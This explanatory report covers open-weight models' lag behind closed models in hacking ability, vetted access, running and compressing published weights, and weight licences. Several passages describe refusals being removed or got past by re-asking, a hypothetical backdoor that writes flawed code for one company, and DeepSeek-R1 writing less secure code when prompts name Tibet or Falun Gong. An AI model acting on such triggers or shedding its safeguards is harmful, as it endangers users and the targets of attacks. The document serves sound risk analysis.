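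The usual waiting period before disclosure also takes up much of the time. Someone who finds a flaw normally gives maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, or publishes about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a maintainer who takes the full 90 days leaves users one to four months to install the fix. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to shorten their update cycles and to rely on measures that work before any particular patch arrives, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

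### Measuring the lag

The time defenders have depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. AISI measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking cryptography or reverse-engineering a program. In difficulty, 18 tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt.

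GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap with Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, was about five months behind.

The second part of the study used simulated company networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI now puts the lag for open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It trusts the network results less because it had only a few networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks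 hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, rating its hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which tasks each model solves. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

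In July CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, before its weights were out. In the ExploitBench test, it had to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, a model earns credit for stages towards a full exploit, such as reproducing a crash or reading memory it should not be able to reach. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the leading models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Counting partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models 76.2%, a figure from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

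Kimi K3 did better in The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. If that is its true success rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The 65% figure would be a poor guide to attacks on a real company, where failed attempts may set off alarms. The simulation has no defenders, no penalty for noisy behaviour and a deliberate route to the goal.

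Safeguards did little to limit these models. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The models are also cheap to run. At list prices, a full-length run through the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lag measured in months doesn't reflect these price differences, though an attacker with a cheaper model can afford many more attempts.

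Two other estimates fall in the same range. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* describes a study that ranked tasks by how long they take human professionals. It found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on its index of hacking ability.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | about 4 months |
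| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | about 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking benchmarks | about 4 months |
| 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | Tasks ranked by human working time | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The evaluators tested different models at different times, so their estimates of the lag would differ somewhat even if they all used the same method. Which skills they tested probably matters more. Open-weight models do relatively well on short tasks and hacking puzzles but relatively badly at finishing an exploit or a long attack, so an index with many exploit-building tasks will show a longer lag.

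That may also explain a disagreement about whether open-weight models lag less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind in general ability. Epoch AI found the reverse. In May it put the general lag at four months, shorter than its later figure for hacking.

Luck may also make the lag look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score may have been partly lucky on that test. Testers often run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early by luck.

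The same analysis distinguishes two kinds of lag that are easily confused when reported as a single number. The backward-looking lag compares today's best open-weight model with older closed ones. The forward-looking lag, which defenders need to know, is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed one. Nobody can measure it until that happens. The two lags can be very different after a sudden jump in closed models, and AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

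### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, planned to publish the weights roughly two weeks later. Assuming a release on 28 August, Glasswing's launch partners had 143 days, or 4.7 months, after the Mythos Preview announcement before outsiders could expect to download GLM-5.3. Counting from late March, when the partners first got access, they had about five months.

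The 4.7-month gap doesn't show how far open-weight models were behind Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 may not have been as good. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws and well behind at exploiting them. On Epoch AI's index, it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which means January or February, counting from its August announcement. If that is right, open-weight models had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

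How soon an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview depends on the size of the April jump. A rough projection can be made by assuming that open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the general trend in closed ones. If Mythos Preview was only a few weeks ahead of that trend, as Point Estimate thinks, the match would come around the end of 2026. If it was seven months ahead, as Epoch AI thinks, the match would come in about May or June 2027. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which is almost the same period, although its prediction was not limited to open weights.

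A longer interval helps only if defenders use it to fix the flaws. On 2 November, about two months after the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights, more than 4,000 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

### Small firms and volunteer maintainers

Giving access only to the most important defenders leaves out most of the others. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that big companies can afford contracts for vetted access, but the independent open-source projects they depend on cannot. The maintainers of those projects still have to deal with whatever the automated tools find. Anthropic accepts that its Glasswing programme is too small. In June, as Glasswing was growing to about 200 members, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

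One reply is that people can benefit from a model they never use. When a large company finds and fixes a flaw in an open-source library, every small firm that installs the update is safer too. OpenAI also lets security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike build GPT-5.5, with looser safeguards, into the products and services they sell, without giving their customers direct access to the model. These products and services are probably more useful to a small firm with no security staff than its own account would be.

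Vetted access helps volunteer software maintainers less, because they mostly lack time. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. More bug reports can leave maintainers with even less time. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, tries to reduce this burden by paying experts to check each flaw and prepare a fix before the report reaches the maintainer. Its first five-day sprint merged dozens of patches. But just over 30 projects had signed up by June, while Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by November.

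Developers have also offered money and access. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and lets maintainers apply for access to its models through a separate programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak* now advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Axios reported in August that Z.ai has a rival offer, which lets maintainers have a GLM model scan their public code. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn says Glasswing and Daybreak have done a lot of good but is uncomfortable that both became paid products after the initial funding.

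Admitting everyone who could use the help would undermine the purpose of vetting. Each new member adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse, and a volunteer is less likely than a bank to have staff watching for that. The less sensitive tiers are a reasonable compromise, since a maintainer who wants to find and fix ordinary bugs rarely needs a model that will write a complete attack.

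## Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer vet its users, because anyone can download the model and run it without an account. Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety tests before putting them on Hugging Face. Spheron, a company that rents out computing hardware, gives the release date as 28 August 2026.

Most of the download is 753 billion numbers, split across many files. A few small files describe the network's structure and how to cut text into tokens. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang use these files to load and run the model. Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, gives test scores and advice on settings. Z.ai does not release the training data.

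A recipient can run the model as it is, but many people change it first. In *GLM-5.3-NVFP4*, ressl describes making a compressed copy the day after the release, in less than five minutes, with three graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models). This kind of compression, called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the method rounds most weights to the nearest available value. It keeps the errors small by dividing the weights into blocks of 16 and giving each block its own scale. ressl had not tested the copy when posting it, but expected it to lose about 1% or less on common benchmarks, because a similar copy of GLM-5.2 had lost that much.

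Recipients can also fine-tune the model and share the result, within the terms of the licence. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 listed 37 compressed versions, three fine-tuned ones and more than 410,000 downloads in a month. The number of users is probably much lower, because one company may download the same files many times. Fine-tuning all the weights takes several times as much memory as running the model, which may be why so few people had published a fine-tuned version.

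### Who can run a 753-billion-weight model

A weight stored in 16 bits takes up two bytes, so GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. At 8 bits per weight, they take up half that, about 750 GB. At 4 bits they would take up about 377 GB, but ressl's copy is 465 GB because it also stores the scales and keeps the most sensitive parts of the network at 16 bits.

The sources for the hardware in the table below are ApXML's *GLM-5.3* for the 16-bit version, Spheron for the 8-bit version and ressl for the smallest version. ressl's setup has so far run only GLM-5.2, which has the same structure as GLM-5.3.

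| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Hardware | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs | 2,256 GB |
| 8 | 753 GB | 8 Nvidia H200 GPUs | 1,128 GB |
| Mostly 4 | 465 GB | 7 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 672 GB |

The memory must also hold the text the model is working on. ApXML allows about 32 GB for this and other overheads in a conversation of 8,000 tokens. GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its weights for any one token, which makes it much faster than its size suggests. All its weights must still be in memory, because the next token may use a different set.

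An ordinary programmer therefore can't run GLM-5.3 at home. A good gaming graphics card has perhaps 32 GB of memory, so even the smallest version in the table would need fifteen cards. Four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers have 512 GB in total, so the commenter who recommended four for GLM-5.2 was probably right, though that leaves little memory for long inputs. A bank or a university could buy a server with eight large GPUs or rent one by the hour. StarCoder takes up only 31 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a single gaming card.

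Most individuals and small firms will need a hosting company to run the model. Featherless AI's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the 8-bit version at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, with a limit of 32,000 tokens at a time. The original can handle about a million, so a customer who wants to load a large codebase should check which version a host is selling. Customers still send their code to somebody else's servers, but they can choose the host and take the same model elsewhere if the service closes or the price goes up.

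### What users gain

Privacy matters most to people with secrets to protect, like the exploit writers at Crowdfense and the investigators at Hugging Face.

A downloaded model also stays the same. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* includes a 40-character identifier for the published version, and ressl's page lists the exact version used to make the compressed copy. If a researcher reports this identifier, readers can later repeat the experiment on identical weights, provided somebody has kept the files. Researchers who used Codex could not give their readers a way to do this.

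Researchers who have the weights can also run experiments that are impossible through an API. They can record the numbers that pass through the network while it writes a program, alter some of them and see how the program changes. AISI says that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require this access. But Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, without being watched by the closed models' developers.

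Published models are often cheaper to use as well. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts. The figures also leave out tasks that either model sometimes failed, where a more expensive model would be most likely to be worth its price. Still, a company that runs thousands of routine jobs a day would save a lot of money.

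### Composer, a product built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor built Composer 2 on weights that another developer had published. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared possible starting models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how well they kept track of a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them at a time.

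Cursor first continued Moonshot's training of the model to predict the next token, using mostly code. It then gave the model programming tasks in simulations of real Cursor sessions. The model tried each task several times, and the training reinforced whatever had led to good solutions. Cursor rewarded correct code, good style and clear communication, and penalised wasted effort, though less heavily on long tasks than on short ones.

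To check this plan with less compute, Cursor used a second open-weight model, a small Qwen. It trained three versions with different amounts of the first stage, then put each through the same second stage. The better a version had become at predicting code, the more it gained from practice. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the finished model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, 37% more than Composer 1.5. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.9 to 61.7.

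eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor's launch announcement of 19 March 2026 did not mention Kimi, and that co-founder Aman Sanger later called this "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot explained there that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks, under a commercial agreement, which suggests that even a company that trains a trillion-weight model may prefer to rent the machines.

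Composer 2.5 uses the same base, but Cursor may not need it much longer. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which says the two companies are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much computing power. Moonshot's weights helped Cursor sell a leading model without having trained one before, and Cursor may soon be a stronger competitor.

### Safeguards after publication

The refusals trained into a model are the only safeguard available to a host that goes out with the weights, and people can remove them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI staff made a version of the company's open-weight model gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and did as well as the original on a general science test. Users who lack the skill to do this can often find a model that someone else has already altered.

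Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and questions about dangerous biology that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

Some developers publish separate filter models. Mistral's Shieldstral is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights can place Shieldstral in front of the chatbot to stop customers from misusing it.

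A model's size may hinder criminals more than refusals or optional filters do, at least for a while. People who can't run GLM-5.3 themselves must use a hosting company, which can close their accounts. But a well-funded attacker can rent bare GPUs and run the model on those.

### Testing the worst case before release

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer learns very little about what an attacker could do with a model by testing it as released. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before publishing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model but not build one of the same quality from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology, and separately in hacking.

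For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

The extra training barely helped. The model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of o3, the leading closed OpenAI model used for comparison. Every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Other ways of improving gpt-oss's performance, such as letting it choose between several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program could fail that many times,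 but an attacker on a live network would probably be noticed.

Removing refusals didn't help gpt-oss with the hacking tasks because it had never refused them. Web access didn't help much either. The model failed mostly for reasons unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on good ideas too early. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level on OpenAI's risk scale in either hacking or biology.

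This was a much better basis for a decision than counting refusals, and it is hard to fault OpenAI for publishing gpt-oss on that basis. But the result depends heavily on what kind of attacker the researchers assumed. The training set contained no previously unknown flaws from real software, and the researchers accept that better tools around the model might have raised its scores. GLM-5.3 also shows how much a model can improve with further training. Z.ai says it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training, yet it scores 54.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A developer testing GLM-5.2 with a small budget and a few hundred exercises could easily have missed that potential for improvement.

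OpenAI also considered marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools and models. In biology, it found that on most tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues recommend judging the total risk as well, because small increases add up. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only a little better than the last one published, but after ten such releases the public can end up with a dangerous model without anyone having decided to release one.

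### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

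The paper acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run several thousand more. It suggests that good data would be harder to get. The research set used as a stand-in for dangerous material and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. The filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing documents along with the question, and a modern coding agent can search the web itself.

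Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and the open version of ESM3 without a large set of viral proteins. Partial filtering seems to achieve less. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology collections by about half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without the cuts.

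Filtering looks much less promising for code. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of the documents, and not on general tendencies such as rudeness. The details of how to grow a particular virus are knowledge of the first kind. Skill at hacking is mostly skill at programming, because someone who understands how a program handles memory, and what happens when it handles it badly, already knows most of what they need to write an exploit. That understanding comes from millions of ordinary files. A developer could remove published exploits and tutorials, which might slow down a beginner. Also removing every bug report and security fix would make the model bad at repairing software, and that is one of the main uses of a code model. Z.ai's experience also counts against filtering, since GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than the company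 expected as the company scaled up later training.

Two newer methods would let a developer publish a model without the skill while keeping it for some users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests training on filtered data, then teaching the removed material to a private copy for trusted customers. It argues that this would be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that controls which parts of the network learn from which data, so that one training run can yield several versions with different abilities. To use either method for hacking skills, a developer would first need a workable way to distinguish dangerous code from ordinary code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved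 problems in this area and says that there is still little research on safety tools made for open weights.

### Trusting a downloaded model

The dangers described so far come from people who download the model. Those people also take a risk themselves, because they have to trust whoever made the model and sometimes a stranger who compressed it.

The simplest risk is that some older formats for storing weights can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file, so a malicious file can take over the machine before the model generates any text. The safetensors format, which both Z.ai and ressl use, stores only numbers and labels. But ressl's suggested launch command includes an option called "trust-remote-code", which allows the loading software to run code that comes with a model. It is safer to read that code first, or to leave the option off if the model works without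 it.

A file's hash can prove that a copy is identical to the one Z.ai published, but it can't verify a compressed copy, because compression changes nearly every number. ressl recorded the source version and the method, so a suspicious user could repeat the conversion and compare the results, though few people will do so.

Harmful behaviour inside the weights is much harder to find, since nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its 753 billion numbers. Someone could, for example, train a model to write sound code for everyone except one company, and it would pass every ordinary test. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a similar case that was probably accidental.

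CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security. It combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan, none of them relevant to the code. It ran every combination five times and had another language model grade the security of the 30,250 answers. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

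When the prompt didn't say who the program was for, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs had security flaws. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, an increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code. It sometimes drew up a detailed plan for the program before refusing.

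The Tibet figure alone is not very strong evidence. With only 250 answers for each of 121 descriptions, a gap of eight percentage points might well appear once or twice by chance. The wider pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significantly worse code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, all subjects a Chinese developer has to be careful about. In a follow-up, the model repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur group with no working login, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Its website for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were far less serious.

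CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write bad code. It suspects that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content also led the model to associate these names with something bad, which affected the code it wrote. A company using any code model could run the same kind of test with its own name and line of business in the prompt.

Because the weights were open, CrowdStrike was able to run the model without DeepSeek's app or API and rule out an outside filter as the cause of the refusals. With a hosted model, an outsider who saw the same refusals could not have told whether they came from the weights or from a filter on the server.

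### Why old flaws survive in new copies

When a developer corrects a problem in a published model, people with downloaded copies have to switch to the new version themselves, and many will never hear about it. Hugging Face lets developers ask for a name and contact details before a download, but Z.ai did not turn this on for GLM-5.3, so it has no list of people to warn.

An ordinary software patch may change only ten lines, but a corrected model usually arrives as a whole new set of weights. Anyone who has compressed or fine-tuned the old model then has to repeat that work on the new one. Compression is quick, but fine-tuning may not be. If Moonshot published a corrected Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to redo all its own training for Composer 2.5 or find a way to fix the flaw in its own version. A team that stays on one version for stability also keeps that version's flaws.

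A flaw can spread to models that contain none of the original weights. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model showed much the same bias, often more strongly.

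## Licences attached to published weights

A developer that publishes weights gives up physical control of them, but it can still attach legal conditions through a licence, usually a short text file next to the weights. The model still runs for people who ignore the licence, so the conditions work only if users choose to follow them or the developer can enforce them.

### The main types of licence

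Developers who want the fewest conditions mostly use the MIT licence or Apache 2.0, both written for ordinary software. The MIT licence lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as every copy includes the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 allows much the same and adds permission to use any patents the contributors hold on the work. It requires anyone who passes on a modified file to mark it as changed.

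Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which came with Kimi K2, adds one condition to the standard MIT License. If a product built on the model has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its owner must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 to users.

Moonshot set much stricter licence terms for Kimi K3 in July 2026. A company that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially. The threshold includes all revenue of the company and its affiliates, not just revenue from K3. The clause covers hosts that give customers "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". It exempts products that use the model only for particular features, and services that only forward requests to another host. A company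 of any size can use K3 internally.

The clause gives Moonshot a chance to share in what large hosts earn from its model. The technology blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Even so, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven outside hosts on the day the weights came out, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. The matching prices might mean the licence had weakened price competition, but hosts may simply copy the developer's price. Featherless AI's input price for GLM-5.3, for example, is the same as Z.ai's for GLM-5.2.

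StarCoder's licence, BigCode OpenRAIL-M (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License), restricts what users of any size may do with the model. Anyone may use, change and sell StarCoder, except for a list of prohibited purposes. The most relevant ban for a code model is on generating malware to harm electronic systems. Because the ban depends on purpose, a security tester who writes an exploit with the system owner's permission is probably within the licence. Unlike a filter, which acts before an exploit exists, a licence only gives someone grounds to complain afterwards.

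Meta released Code Llama under its own licence, the Llama 2 Community License. A company whose products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users" when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. Only a handful of Meta's largest competitors had that many users. Everyone else could use the model commercially if they followed a policy that bans uses such as creating malware. They could not use its output to improve a language model outside the Llama family.

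Non-commercial licences are stricter still. Meta released InCoder, a 2022 model that can fill gaps in existing code, under a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use. Mistral published the first Codestral in 2024 under a "non-production" licence for research and testing. This licence counts a company's own employees as end users, so a firm could evaluate Codestral but had to buy a commercial licence before its programmers could rely on it for their daily work.

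MiniMax, a Chinese developer, borrowed from several of these types for its M3 model. The licence grants rights only "for non-commercial purposes", then lets companies use M3 commercially if they display "Built with MiniMax M3". If the products that use M3 earn up to $20 million a year, the company must also send MiniMax one email. Above that, it needs written permission. The licence also bans some uses, including any military purpose. It defines commercial use as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", nearly the same phrase as in the Creative Commons licence. But its examples are as broad as supporting a company's "operations", so it is unclear whether a shop that uses M3 to maintain its own website has to send the email.

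### What the leading models use now

The table covers seven prominent open-weight models, with terms as of early September 2026. NVIDIA (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro under the MIT licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* gives the terms of the smaller Qwen model, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the $50 million threshold for the larger one.

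| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | Hosts with over $10 billion in revenue must pass a security review |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Hosts and "AI Work Assistant" businesses with over $50 million in revenue need a separate licence; large products must display the model's name |
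| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue need an agreement; large products must display the model's name |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Commercial users must display the model's name and notify MiniMax or get permission; some uses banned |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe how American and Chinese developers have swapped approaches to licensing. Custom licences like Llama's were typical of an earlier period, and DeepSeek also used one for V3. DeepSeek then released R1 under MIT, and many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025. In 2026 Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers began adding conditions to the licences of their strongest models. For example, GLM-5.2 had a plain MIT licence in June, but GLM-5.3 had a custom one by the end of August.

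Alibaba and Z.ai now each release the weights of a smaller model on standard terms and put conditions on the large one. The conditions may still leave users better off, because Alibaba did not publish the weights of its previous flagship and might otherwise have withheld these too.

Users seem to prefer the smaller models, but the licence may not be the reason. An Italian company's blog post, *GLM-5.3*, reports that by 2 September people had downloaded GLM-5.3-Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. Flash has fewer than half as many weights, so many more people can run it, and this alone could explain the difference.

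### What a start-up could do with each licence

Suppose a start-up with $3 million in yearly revenue wants to fine-tune a model on hospital software. It plans to sell the result inside a coding tool and publish the new weights.

| Licence | Can it sell the tool? | Can it publish the new weights? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, with the original notices |
| Kimi K2 or K3 | Yes | Yes, with the original notice and conditions |
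| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | Yes, if its customers' terms include the banned uses | Yes, if the new licence includes the banned uses |
| Llama 2 Community License | Yes, within Meta's use policy | Yes, with a copy of Meta's agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | Yes, after emailing MiniMax, and with its name on display | Yes, but the next commercial user must also follow MiniMax's terms |
| Non-commercial or non-production | Not without a separate licence | Usually, but only for others to use on the same limited terms |

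At this size, the start-up can do nearly everything it wants under every type of licence except the last. As it grows, a tool built on Kimi K2 or K3 would have to display the model's name once it earned more than $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. With MiniMax M3, the start-up would need written permission at $20 million a year. Growth would never trigger Meta's limit of 700 million users, because Meta counts only the users a company had when Llama 2 was released.

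If the start-up also sold access to K3 through an API, it would be a host and would need Moonshot's agreement once its revenue passed $20 million over twelve months. Qwen's licence covers hosts and any "AI Work Assistant business", which could well include a coding tool.

Being bought could also mean that a company needs an agreement. The K3 clause applies if the company "or any of its affiliates" runs a hosting business, and then covers "any commercial purpose". A start-up that sold its tool to hospitals without an agreement might therefore need one once a cloud company bought the start-up, even if the tool had not changed.

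A developer can also change its terms between versions, as MiniMax did repeatedly in 2026. *MiniMax Model License* (2026), an entry in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, dates the terms for M2.5 to February. For M2.7, MiniMax required written permission for all commercial use, according to the database's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026). It relaxed this requirement for M3. The start-up should save the licence along with the exact weights it downloads, though this may be difficult. A user of Qwen3-Coder-Next reported in *license_link points to a missing LICENSE file (404)* that the model's page listed the licence as Apache 2.0 but linked to a missing file.

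The start-up would be wise to choose DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.8-27B unless one of the restricted models were clearly better at its task. With either model, it could raise money, sell an API or find a buyer without asking the model's developer for permission.

### How conditions pass to later models

StarCoder's OpenRAIL-M licence bans uses such as creating malware, and those bans still apply after someone fine-tunes the model. They cover all modified versions of StarCoder, including other models trained to imitate it. Anyone who distributes a version must include the same bans in their own terms, and so must any recipient who passes it on. A start-up that fine-tunes StarCoder may add its own conditions or keep its new weights private, but it may not publish them under a plain MIT licence, since that would drop the bans.

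MiniMax's terms for M3 work in much the same way. Users promise not to use "the Software or any derivatives of the Software" for the banned purposes, or let others do so. Another MiniMax licence requires people to pass on a copy of the agreement and to put "MiniMax" at the start of the name of any model they improve with its materials and then distribute. Meta's Llama 3 licence has a similar rule for the name "Llama 3", so the two requirements would conflict if a developer used both companies' materials to improve a model and then distributed it.

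Passing a licence down a chain of fine-tuned models depends on everyone who shares a copy. If one person posts a fine-tuned copy without the licence file, everyone who downloads it may believe in good faith that it has no conditions. Several copies later, nobody may remember which model it came from.

### Recording consent with a gated download

Publishers can gate model weights behind a form to make sure that people have at least seen the terms. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for Apertus, a family of general language models from Swiss public research institutions. Visitors must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights from Hugging Face. The system records each agreement, and the Apertus team can use the gate to tell people about updates.

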